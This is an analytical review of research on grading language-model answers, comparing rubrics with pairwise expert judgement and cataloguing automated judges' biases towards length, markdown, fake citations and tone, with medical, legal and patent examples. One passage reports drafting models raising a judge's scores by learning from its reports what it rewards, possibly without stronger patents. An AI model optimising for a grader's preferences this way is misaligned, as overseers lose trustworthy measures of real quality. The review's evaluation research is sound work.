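A maintainer or a client can compare work with the project or the brief, but a patient's question often omits facts that determine whether the advice is good. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to satisfy medical rubrics. One practising clinician then reviewed its answers to 56 questions about the heart, scoring seven qualities from 1 to 5.

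| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Patient communication | 4.05 |
| Clinical correctness | 3.84 |
| Actionability | 3.75 |
| Completeness | 3.59 |
| Appropriate emergency referral (32 cases) | 3.53 |
| Safety | 3.52 |
| Context awareness | 2.64 |

The clinician flagged only one incorrect fact in the 56 answers but considered just 34 answers clinically acceptable without reservation. The most common failure, in nine cases, was not asking for clinical context. Overly broad disclaimers and missed emergency referrals occurred in five cases each, and false reassurance in four. Correctness averaged only 3.84, presumably because the clinician also took points off for true statements that didn't fit the case.

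Ahmadi and colleagues report that one of the 56 answers (under 2%) was unsafe. But the clinician rated eight answers, on a separate scale for severity of harm, as risking serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical input. The second figure is more relevant to a patient at home, who may well act on the answer alone.

The scores come from one reviewer and one small model, so they can't show how other cardiologists would judge or how larger models would do. The order of the qualities is somewhat more trustworthy than the scores, because a generally strict reviewer would lower all seven. Context awareness also had the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 1.65. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 1.97, so many answers probably scored near the top or bottom of the scale. Some questions, such as what an ECG measures, can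 be answered well without knowing anything about the person.

An answer can be actionable but lack context awareness. In an invented case, a woman with high blood pressure asks how to eat less salt. The answer suggests replacing table salt with a potassium-based substitute, tells her which supermarket shelf to look on, and gives her two recipes for tonight. Such substitutes lower blood pressure, and she could follow every step. However, if she has kidney disease or takes spironolactone, a drug that makes the body retain potassium, the substitute could raise her blood potassium enough to disturb her heart rhythm.

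This answer's clear instructions make it more dangerous, because she might have gone to a pharmacist first if it had been vaguer. Yet a rater who looked only at actionability would give it full marks. It would also do well on practical utility, the category in which PRBench's experts put concrete next steps.

A general disclaimer such as "Consult your doctor before changing your diet" would hardly help, because it applies to everyone and gives her no reason to think of her kidneys. It works better to tell her not to use the substitute if she has kidney disease or takes medicine that raises potassium. But as with the diabetes tablets, she has to know what her medicine does. Asking which medicines she takes avoids that problem but delays the advice, and she may not reply. Many doctors would probably accept the specific warning for a question about salt, but insist on asking first if she had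 mentioned chest pain.

Missing context causes trouble in office work too, but GDPval mostly avoids this problem because its requests contain the full background. Graders considered 89% of the published tasks well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem or what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. It couldn't ask questions, so the test measured how well it could fill the gaps by itself, whereas a new employee given the same short request would probably have asked the manager.

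## Can experts put everything they value into a list of criteria?

University markers also find that work can do well on a list of criteria and still not be good, the problem that made the Remote Labor Index researchers give up their rubrics. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes teachers who judge an essay brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Many then adjust the marks for the separate criteria until the total fits their overall impression.

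Sadler gives several explanations, and some of the problems they describe would be easier to fix than others. Any list leaves out some criteria. Sadler once gathered more than 50 for written work from published lists, whereas a typical rubric has 6 to 12, so a longer list might help. Adding up points also ignores how qualities work together and, as in PRBench, lets strengths make up for a serious fault. A better scoring rule could partly fix this.

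Tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know from experience but can't fully put into words, would be a harder limit. A senior lawyer might recognise a persuasive brief at once but be unable to list in advance what makes one persuasive.

Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it doesn't show how often these conflicts occur or whether the overall impression is the better guide. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, observed the process more directly by asking 12 lecturers to think aloud as they graded two assignments each. The lecturers judged the work as a whole, and many never used the written criteria. The others mostly used them afterwards to check, refine or justify a grade. A marker may therefore complete a rubric to match a grade they reached another way.

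If the overall judgement comes first, examiners could simply ask for it through pairwise comparisons. The case for these goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare better than they score. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, applies the method to education, where a statistical model turns many comparisons into scores. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each piece a strength θ:

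probability that A beats B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Two equally strong pieces each win half the time, while a piece that is ahead by 0.7 wins about 67% of the time. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) objects that the method's supporters treat the psychology superficially.

### Criteria that change during grading

A list can also be incomplete because people think of some criteria only when an answer reminds them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software developers grade a language model that picked out names from 100 tweets. The developers changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

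The developers had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they were grading by. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another wasn't sure whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

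The developers may have relaxed the rule on proper nouns because they understood the task better, or they may just have lowered their standard to suit what the model could do. They also weren't judging professional work, but the dietitians and teachers who wrote criteria before and after reading answers also added to their lists. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant whose criteria included blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child. Any paediatrician could have stated that in advance, but this participant thought of it only while considering the cases.

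In these examples people could state the new criterion once they noticed it, so criteria drift is not evidence that the criterion was tacit. It is a reason to test a rubric on real answers before relying on it. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) did this by applying their own rubrics to writing samples, and they found logical flaws and sharpened the descriptions of each level.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

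Comparing the two methods requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from either of them. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues built the differences in quality into the answers themselves. They took 30 tasks from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, such as rewriting an indemnity clause in a client's favour or drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered each task at three levels: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompts were identical except for the level they requested on six dimensions:

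- analytical depth, or how far the answer follows up implications and indirect effects
- precision, or attention to the exact wording of documents
- completeness
- clarity of reasoning
- judgement, or willingness to take a position
- nuance, or the handling of ambiguity and competing interpretations

A lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the resulting differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

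The 51 lawyers who graded the answers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. On one task, a lawyer used a rubric written by legal experts to score an answer from each level, then on the next task compared three answers in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
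| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per verdict | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The comparisons did better on both measures of quality, but the gap is 0.758 for the rank correlation and 0.127 for the win rate. The win rate is the share of individual verdicts in which a lawyer preferred the higher-level answer or gave it more points, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. For the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues first pooled all the verdicts on a task and ranked the three levels. The correct order gets 1, an order with two neighbouring levels swapped gets 0.5, and the reverse order gets −1. Guessing would average 0.

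Part of the difference in the gaps comes from the scales, since the rank correlation has twice the range. Pooling explains most of the rest. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of picking the higher level, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The real results were close to this, with pooled comparisons putting two levels in the intended order in 91% of cases and pooled rubric scores doing so in 57%.

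A developer who ranks models with many raters can therefore expect something like the larger gap. A law partner choosing between two drafts should expect the smaller one, because individual lawyers still picked the lower-level answer in a third of comparisons. Pooling judgments removes only the errors that differ between lawyers, so any bias they share remains no matter how many take part.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

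Yang and colleagues found that, on individual criteria, answers from two different levels got the same points about three quarters of the time. Even when an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer got more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. This could happen if most criteria check for content that Claude either included at every level or left out at every level.

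The rubrics also covered the six dimensions unevenly. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the 84 criteria matched one of the dimensions, but most of those were about completeness. One of the 30 rubrics had only two criteria, which makes it hard to distinguish three levels.

The prompts for Claude described depth, nuance and judgement in one sentence each, and that was enough to produce differences that lawyers noticed. So the absence of these qualities from the rubrics doesn't mean that experts can't put them into words. A rubric could include a criterion such as "says which objection is strongest and why", though a grader might still need experience to tell whether the choice was a good one. The experiment shows that these rubrics missed much of the intended difference, but other rubrics might capture more of it.

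An older experiment also suggests that comparing isn't better in itself. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) used 150 English exam essays that one group of examiners had marked and another had compared in pairs. Benton and Gallacher turned the marks into mock comparisons, in which the essay with the higher mark won. With the same number of comparisons and the same kind of statistical model, the mock comparisons predicted pupils' other English results about as well as the real ones did. They conclude that the method's strength comes from collecting many judgements and combining them well.

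It is unclear how much the statistics matter. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalysed other studies and found that simpler scores were less reliable or valid in only about a fifth of cases. The two methods also overlap in practice. According to a 2022 editorial in the journal *Research Matters*, some judges can compare two pieces of work only by marking each one, even when told not to.

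But Benton and Gallacher's explanation doesn't fit *JudgmentBench* well. The lawyers produced almost equal numbers of rubric scores and comparisons. Each lawyer who used a rubric also scored all three levels of a task, so a strict lawyer would have lowered all three scores. The gap must come mainly from the content of the rubrics or from whatever the lawyers responded to when they compared answers.

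### How much of the advantage was length?

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a program that scored answers only by word count would have had a win rate of 0.993, far above the lawyers' 0.669. Average length also rose with each level in all 30 tasks, so the program's rank correlation would have been 1.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the lengths reversed. The researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker answer in each pair to be longer than the excellent one by about the original difference, so a 1,000-word answer paired with a 1,500-word one grew to about 2,000 words. The excellent answers were unchanged, but their win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

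To estimate the role of length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. With L for the effect of length and Q for everything else, in percentage points:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length was associated with about 66% of the original 20.3 points above chance. The estimate is imprecise, and the share left for other qualities could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

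Under the same model, the excellent answers would win 57.0% of the time if both answers were equally long, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. This suggests that length could account for much of the comparisons' lead over rubrics, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different pairs and the rubric scores weren't corrected for length.

The 66% isn't purely a measure of bias, because a legal answer that covers more exceptions needs more words, and Claude may have written a better analysis when it could write more. Benton and Gallacher found that essay length was no more closely related to scores from comparisons than to ordinary marks, so comparing doesn't always favour longer answers.

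But the lawyers' speed suggests that they may have taken shortcuts. In half of the comparisons, one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. Judges in the essay study got through about 300 words a minute, and at that pace the extra words alone would take two minutes to read, slightly longer than the median comparison took. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, which saved some reading, but many lawyers must have skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the time saved may partly reflect rules of thumb such as favouring the longer answer.

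### What happened with automated judges

Yang and colleagues gave the same tasks to eight automated judges, and all eight had a higher win rate with comparisons than with rubrics. These are five of them, with the lawyers for reference:

| Rater | Win rate, comparison | Win rate, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
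| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did, but counting words would have done better still, so the result doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work. Only lawyers took the test with reversed lengths, so it isn't clear how much the automated judges relied on length.

With a rubric, GPT-5.4 did worse than chance because of the penalties it applied. On average, it gave intermediate answers 9.4 points and deducted 1.9, leaving 7.5. It gave excellent answers 10.3 points but deducted 3.0, leaving 7.3. A longer answer probably contains more for a strict judge to object to. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4's average scores were higher for excellent answers than for intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the lawyers' penalties made little difference.

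GPT-5.4-mini's comparisons matched the lawyers' rankings better than the full-sized GPT-5.4's did, with average rank correlations of 0.611 and 0.375 respectively. Surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings predicted the choices of GPT-5.4-mini and the lawyers better than they predicted GPT-5.4's. The smaller model may therefore agree with the lawyers partly because both respond to how an answer looks.

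### Tacit knowledge or an easier task?

Yang and colleagues suggest that comparisons may have an advantage because they are easier than scoring, or because they let lawyers use tacit knowledge that a rubric leaves out. They say their design can't fully separate these explanations, or rule out that the supplied rubrics poorly matched the qualities the researchers varied. The design also can't separate a bias towards long answers from a preference for the extra substance in them.

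The most experienced lawyers gained the least from comparing. The win rate was 5 percentage points higher with comparisons than with rubrics among lawyers with at least 20 years of experience, and 19 points higher among those with four to seven years. If tacit knowledge were the main reason comparisons did better, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most. But there were only seven lawyers in the most senior group, and they may also have been less impressed by long answers, which this experiment would count as an error.

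Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts with real verdicts, such as whether an examiner granted a patent or a conference accepted a paper. They trained one model to predict the verdicts from the full texts, and another to predict them from only scores on written criteria and the results of simple programmed checks. Algorithms had found these criteria and checks by looking for what distinguished the successful texts.

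In law, software, mathematics and journalism, the criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the preferences that the full model could predict. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. The uncaptured share tended to be larger where more people took part in the verdict. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that this share is tacit knowledge, though they tested several other explanations for it.

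The 85% figure is encouraging for rubrics, but the legal texts were patents, comments on proposed regulations and answers on a legal forum, not briefs or client memos. The algorithms also saw which texts had succeeded before they proposed criteria. An expert who writes a rubric in advance doesn't have that information and would probably capture less.

### The case for a written list

Sadler favours reconsidering holistic judgement but acknowledges its weaknesses. A marker who has just read several excellent essays may be too hard on an average one, and may become stricter or more lenient over a long session. Knowing or disliking the student can also affect the grade. Judging one criterion at a time doesn't necessarily prevent these problems, but when criteria are published, students at least know what to aim for and have grounds to question a grade.

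Written criteria also make it easier to investigate a bad result. Because the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had scored each criterion, Yang and colleagues could see that most criteria didn't separate the levels. The comparisons contained no such record, so the researchers had to bring lawyers back for 300 more judgements to learn how much length mattered. A hospital can hardly run a new experiment each time it wants to know why its doctors rejected a model's answers, so a rubric is more useful for that purpose, provided the doctors really used the criteria and didn't fill them in afterwards, as many of the lecturers did.

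Yang and colleagues suggest that raters could also use a rubric as a guide while comparing answers. This may help automated judges only modestly. In *MENLO* (2025), a test of how natural answers sound in 47 languages, rubrics improved macro F1 by an average of 4.3% when judges scored single answers, but by only about 1% when they compared two. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does the reverse, deriving criteria from comparisons.

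## What do automated judges reward that experts do not?

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) directly tested an automated judge. The researchers recruited ten registered dietitians, including the one who wanted answers to stress the dangers of the ketogenic diet, and ten clinical psychologists. The dietitians averaged 9.6 years of experience and the psychologists 15.2. For each field, they wrote 25 questions of the kind people ask a chatbot, on subjects such as food allergies, managing a disease through diet, anxiety and bipolar disorder. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all of them.

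The experts saw both answers, picked the better one overall, then answered two narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate or more personal. They gave a short reason for each choice. GPT-4, the automated judge, did the same task twice, once with ordinary instructions and once when told to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist. The table shows how often its choices matched the experts'.

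| | Dietetics | Dietetics, acting as expert | Mental health | Mental health, acting as expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |

The experts agreed with one another on overall preference 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. The judge with ordinary instructions agreed with the experts 11 or 12 percentage points less often than that. Choosing at random between the two answers would have matched the experts about half the time.

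Acting as an expert helped the judge less than the percentages suggest. The overall figures are all multiples of 4%, which is what we would expect if each of the 25 questions counted once. A 4-point rise would then mean one more question in each field. Szymanski and colleagues quote only the higher pair of figures, 68% and 64%, in their abstract.

The figures for the narrower questions are even less reliable. Each field has 50 questions, two for each of 25 comparisons, spread over five categories, so each percentage is based on about ten questions. When the judge acted as a psychologist, its agreement on clarity fell from 70% to 40%, a difference of about three questions. Some categories also mix different qualities. Clarity includes a question about which answer is more comprehensive, and in mental health, professional standards includes one about which answer is more encouraging.

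### Detail mistaken for clarity

The written reasons give more detail on where the judge and the experts differed. Szymanski and colleagues sorted these reasons into five themes: accuracy and expert knowledge, clear communication, referral and tone, relevance to the client, and depth.

Experts and the automated judge both cited clarity, but their criteria for it differed. The experts wanted plain words, a sensible order and no filler. One psychologist liked an answer because it was "short, sweet, and to the point", and added that the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and worry more after reading a longer answer. The judge often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, and comprehensiveness and detail were the reasons it gave most often overall.

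The experts did value depth when it served a purpose. A dietitian preferred an answer on lowering cholesterol because it explained why it included each food, so the client could learn to choose for himself. But a psychologist favoured an answer that simply told the person to get help and draw up a treatment plan, because someone in that position needed that advice more than a survey of diagnoses and treatments.

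The judge also missed harm. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. In cases like this, the judge tended to repeat details from the answer without mentioning the danger or the missing information. The automated judges that overlooked sentences therapists had marked as toxic made a similar mistake.

The experts and the automated judge mostly agreed on referral and tone. Both favoured answers that sent people to a dietitian or a therapist, and the judge sometimes favoured a positive tone, as the experts did. Both also favoured practical steps, but the judge sometimes credited one answer for steps that both answers contained, so something else must have decided those verdicts.

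In general, the experts' reasons added knowledge from their practice, while the judge's mostly restated the question or the answers. The judge gave its reasons only after choosing, so they are weak evidence of how it chose. The researchers also report no counts for the themes, so it isn't clear how often a dangerous answer won because the judge ignored the danger.

GPT-4 and the two models that wrote the answers are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. It matters more now whether newer judges reward the same qualities.

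### Did the judge learn its taste from lay people?

Szymanski and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 agreed less with experts because its training relied on lay people's preferences. They recruited ten lay raters for each field through the recruitment site Prolific and asked them which answer was better overall. GPT-4 agreed with the lay raters 80% of the time in both fields. When it acted as an expert, that agreement fell to 76%, but its agreement with the experts rose.

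The pattern fits the suspicion, but the study didn't vary a model's training to test it. Lay raters and GPT-4 may both respond to features anyone can see, such as how much an answer covers, regardless of what GPT-4 was trained on. A direct test would tune one copy of a model on experts' choices and another on lay people's choices about the same answers, then compare the two as judges. Szymanski and colleagues propose tuning on experts' feedback as future work.

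The difference between lay raters and experts is reported as highly significant (p < 0.0001). A result that strong needs far more than 25 independent verdicts per group, but the ten people in each group all judged the same 25 pairs, so their verdicts were not independent. Counted by question, the gap is four questions in dietetics and five in mental health. The gap is in the same direction in both fields, which makes it more believable, but its size is uncertain.

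### High marks for bad law

A judge misled by fluent writing should do worst where the writing is good and the content is wrong. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) encountered such a case in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, when they gave three models the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates receive the facts of a case and have two hours to draft a judgment. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and must make no fundamental errors.

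The official examining committee marked the judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model. GPT-4o, acting as an automated judge, then marked them using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis of the case. The marks below are in the order GPT-4.1, Claude, Bielik.

| Criterion (maximum) | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
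| Legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total (100) | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

The judge and the committee gave the two larger models nearly the same marks for language and style, but very different marks for substance. GPT-4.1's two totals differ by 51 points, 28 of them for legal provisions. The committee found that the models had cited nonexistent articles and misapplied real ones, and that GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case". The judge gave all three models 28 out of 30 for their use of the law.

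The judge also barely distinguished good work from bad. The committee's scores for the best and worst judgments differed by 29 points, while the judge's scores for the same two differed by only five. Subtracting 50 points from every mark would therefore not have fixed its grading.

GPT-4o was given the correct analysis, so ignorance of Polish procurement law can't fully explain this. It seems to have checked whether the judgments looked like legal reasoning rather than whether the reasoning agreed with the analysis. Karp and colleagues describe its feedback as superficial. The committee members also thought the judgments looked formally correct at first glance, but they changed their minds on closer reading.

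Three scripts on a single case are very little evidence, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model. The committee also appears to contradict itself, faulting Claude for naming one adjudicator where the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several where the case needed one. But an error like that would shift a score by a few points, and the gap is around 50 or more for every script.

Newer models show a milder version of the same inflation in patent work. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) used several set-ups built on GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 to turn scientific reports into patent applications. An automated judge scored each draft five times, from 1 to 10 on five qualities, and the researchers averaged the scores. A patent attorney independently scored 22 of the drafts on the same qualities.

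| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's score minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.825 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure (how fully the text describes the invention) | 0.624 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.207 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.103 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to objections from the patent office | 0.042 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.717 | +1.85 |

Only figures and disclosure have significant correlations of their own, although the overall correlation of 0.717 looks respectable. The judge's scores distinguished drafts with better drawings and fuller descriptions. They did not clearly distinguish drafts that were ready to file or would survive an examiner's objections, which is where a client most needs an attorney's opinion.

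The study can't show whether the judge recognises strong claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent protects. The judge's and the attorney's scores for claim strength had a correlation of just 0.103, but the judge's average score for a draft differed from the attorney's by only 0.32 points on average. Together, these figures suggest that both gave nearly all the drafts about the same mark, which leaves too little variation for the correlation to be informative.

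The evidence that the judge scores generously is stronger. For every quality except claims, its average error equals its average excess over the attorney's score, so it must have scored practically every draft at least as high as the attorney did. All these comparisons depend on one attorney, however, and the excess would be smaller with a more lenient one.

Koike-Akino and colleagues also let the drafting models revise their work using the judge's reports. After several rounds, the score of a fast, low-effort version of GPT-5.6 rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the reports and to 6.33 without them. The score of a slower, high-effort version rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with them and to 6.73 without. The models had clearly learned from the reports what the judge rewarded, but the same judge gave these scores. Better drawings and longer descriptions could have produced the gains without making the patents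 any stronger.

### Human writing at the bottom of the table

The automated patent judge rated most of the AI drafts above those of a skilled human drafter, especially on disclosure and figures, the two qualities on which its scores most exceeded the attorney's. A much larger study of literature reviews found an even sharper reversal.

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The researchers compared pairs of unlabelled literature reviews, some by people and some by nine AI systems, and made about 3,000 judgements. They chose the better review on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research, and overall usefulness as a starting point. An automated judge, Qwen3-235B, then compared 500 of the same pairs.

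Both rankings use Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. On overall usefulness, the experts put the human reviews first with 1,669 points and GPT-5.2's second with 1,449. At those ratings, the human review should beat GPT-5.2's about 78% of the time. The automated judge gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490 points and put the human reviews eighth out of ten, with 310.

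Leaving out the human reviews, the judge ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with only two pairs of adjacent systems swapped. A developer using this judge to compare AI systems would have reached nearly the same conclusions as the experts, but would have got the wrong answer about whether AI had overtaken human researchers.

Zhao and colleagues think the judge mistakes the fluency typical of language models for quality. It did not seem to favour only its own model family, since the two systems it ranked highest came from OpenAI and Perplexity. The judge agreed with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 75% of individual verdicts on overall usefulness, but with the experts on only 61%. Automated judges therefore seem to share some preferences, so a second one isn't an independent check on the first.

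But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the prose. The human reviews may also have differed from the AI ones in length, layout and choice of sources, any of which could have led the judge to rate them lower. The experts may have recognised human writing and favoured it. A cleaner test would be to have a model rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their content, then check whether the judge rated them higher.

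The experts' preferences suggest what the judge missed. Their ranking for overall usefulness was almost the same as their rankings for structure (a correlation of 0.99) and research suggestions (0.96). Reviews they considered well structured sort earlier work into categories that explain how the approaches relate, while weaker ones list papers one by one. Zhao and colleagues found that AI reviews often read like efficient bibliographies. The judge's rankings were closest to the experts' on coverage, which is easier to check than whether a set of categories makes sense of a field.

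GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the experts on overall usefulness more than Qwen3-235B did, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.81 against 0.47. (The published rankings give 0.64 for Qwen, perhaps because Zhao and colleagues recalculated the experts' ranking for the 500 pairs.) So a good deal of the mismatch comes from the choice of judge. But a judge that put the human reviews sixth and everything else in the experts' order would still reach 0.82, so the higher correlations don't show that the stronger judges rank human reviews as highly as the experts did. GPT-5.4 also did worse than Qwen on support for claims, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.44.

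### Length, layout, tone and position

Researchers can test some explanations directly by changing one feature of an answer and leaving the rest alone. Length is the most familiar explanation. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, and found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They used only one set of instructions, so the result may not hold for others. Opposite effects, such as rewarding extra content and penalizing padding, can also cancel out in a correlation across ordinary answers.

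Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge would call a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer short, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

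The newest judges appear to penalize padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge compared pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, with one answer in each pair clearer than the other. When the researchers padded the clearer answer, all five judges changed some of their verdicts against it.

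This could be a step towards the experts' view. Padding makes a clear answer less clear, so the psychologist who liked short answers might have switched too. The instructions also told the judges to ignore length, which may have made them less likely to favour long answers. No dietitian or psychologist took part, so we don't know whether the models' judgments would now match those of professionals on how much a client should have to read. Human experts can favour length too, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often changed their preference when the weaker answer became the longer one.

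Layout affected most of the judges in Soumik's study more than length did. The judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

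Markdown can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs to check this. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas the four automated judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to set a standard, and they weren't professionals judging work in their own field. Dietitians who saw real answers asked for headings and bullet points, so experts might choose markdown more often than these two people but less often than the automated judges. A judge that picks the formatted version nine times out of ten when the content is the same will favour models that format heavily.

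Fake citations, such as an invented book or web address, still affected the 2026 judges' verdicts in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. This is a serious weakness in law or medicine, where an expert would look the reference up. GPT-4o similarly gave 28 points for legal provisions that the committee considered worthless.

Emotional wording also swayed the judges when researchers presented the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Few teachers would want a fearful solution to a mathematics problem, so a judge isn't obviously wrong to mark one down, even though the answer is still correct. We can't infer from this how a judge would treat a sentence reassuring a frightened patient, which many experts would welcome.

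Tone may matter more as developers move to cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option rather than text and cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, worse than chance. Several models also favored whichever answer most people supposedly preferred.

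Older conventional judges often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, but the five newest, from 2026, rarely do. This well-known bias varied widely among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first and second answers almost equally often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points away from an even split, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away.

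Those last two judges nevertheless gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the task, with a reliability above 0.95. A judge can be consistently wrong, because a habit of favouring one position produces the same error every time. The patent judge's five scores for a draft also mostly varied by less than half a point, yet their average was well above the attorney's score. Running a judge several times therefore shows how much its scores vary by chance, but not whether an expert would agree with them.

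A good record on general tests is also a poor guide to a judge's reliability. Llama 3.3 ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Models like this may have learned which answers people tend to prefer without being able to tell which are correct. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that upgrading the judge to a new model can change the scores of identical answers, so an apparent improvement in the model being tested may only reflect the change of judge.

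## Do experts agree with one another enough to serve as the standard?

Automated judges often disagree with experts, but so do other experts. If two dietitians differ on a quarter of the answers they read, an automated judge that differs from each of them on a quarter does no worse than a third dietitian would. Several studies suggest that much of the gap between automated judges and experts could be ordinary variation in professional judgement.

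For PRBench, the law and finance benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several automated judges mark the criteria for 101 tasks as met or not met. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, slightly better on kappa (0.605 against 0.589) and slightly worse on macro F1 (0.802 against 0.813). Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, agreed with them less on both measures (0.535 and 0.765).

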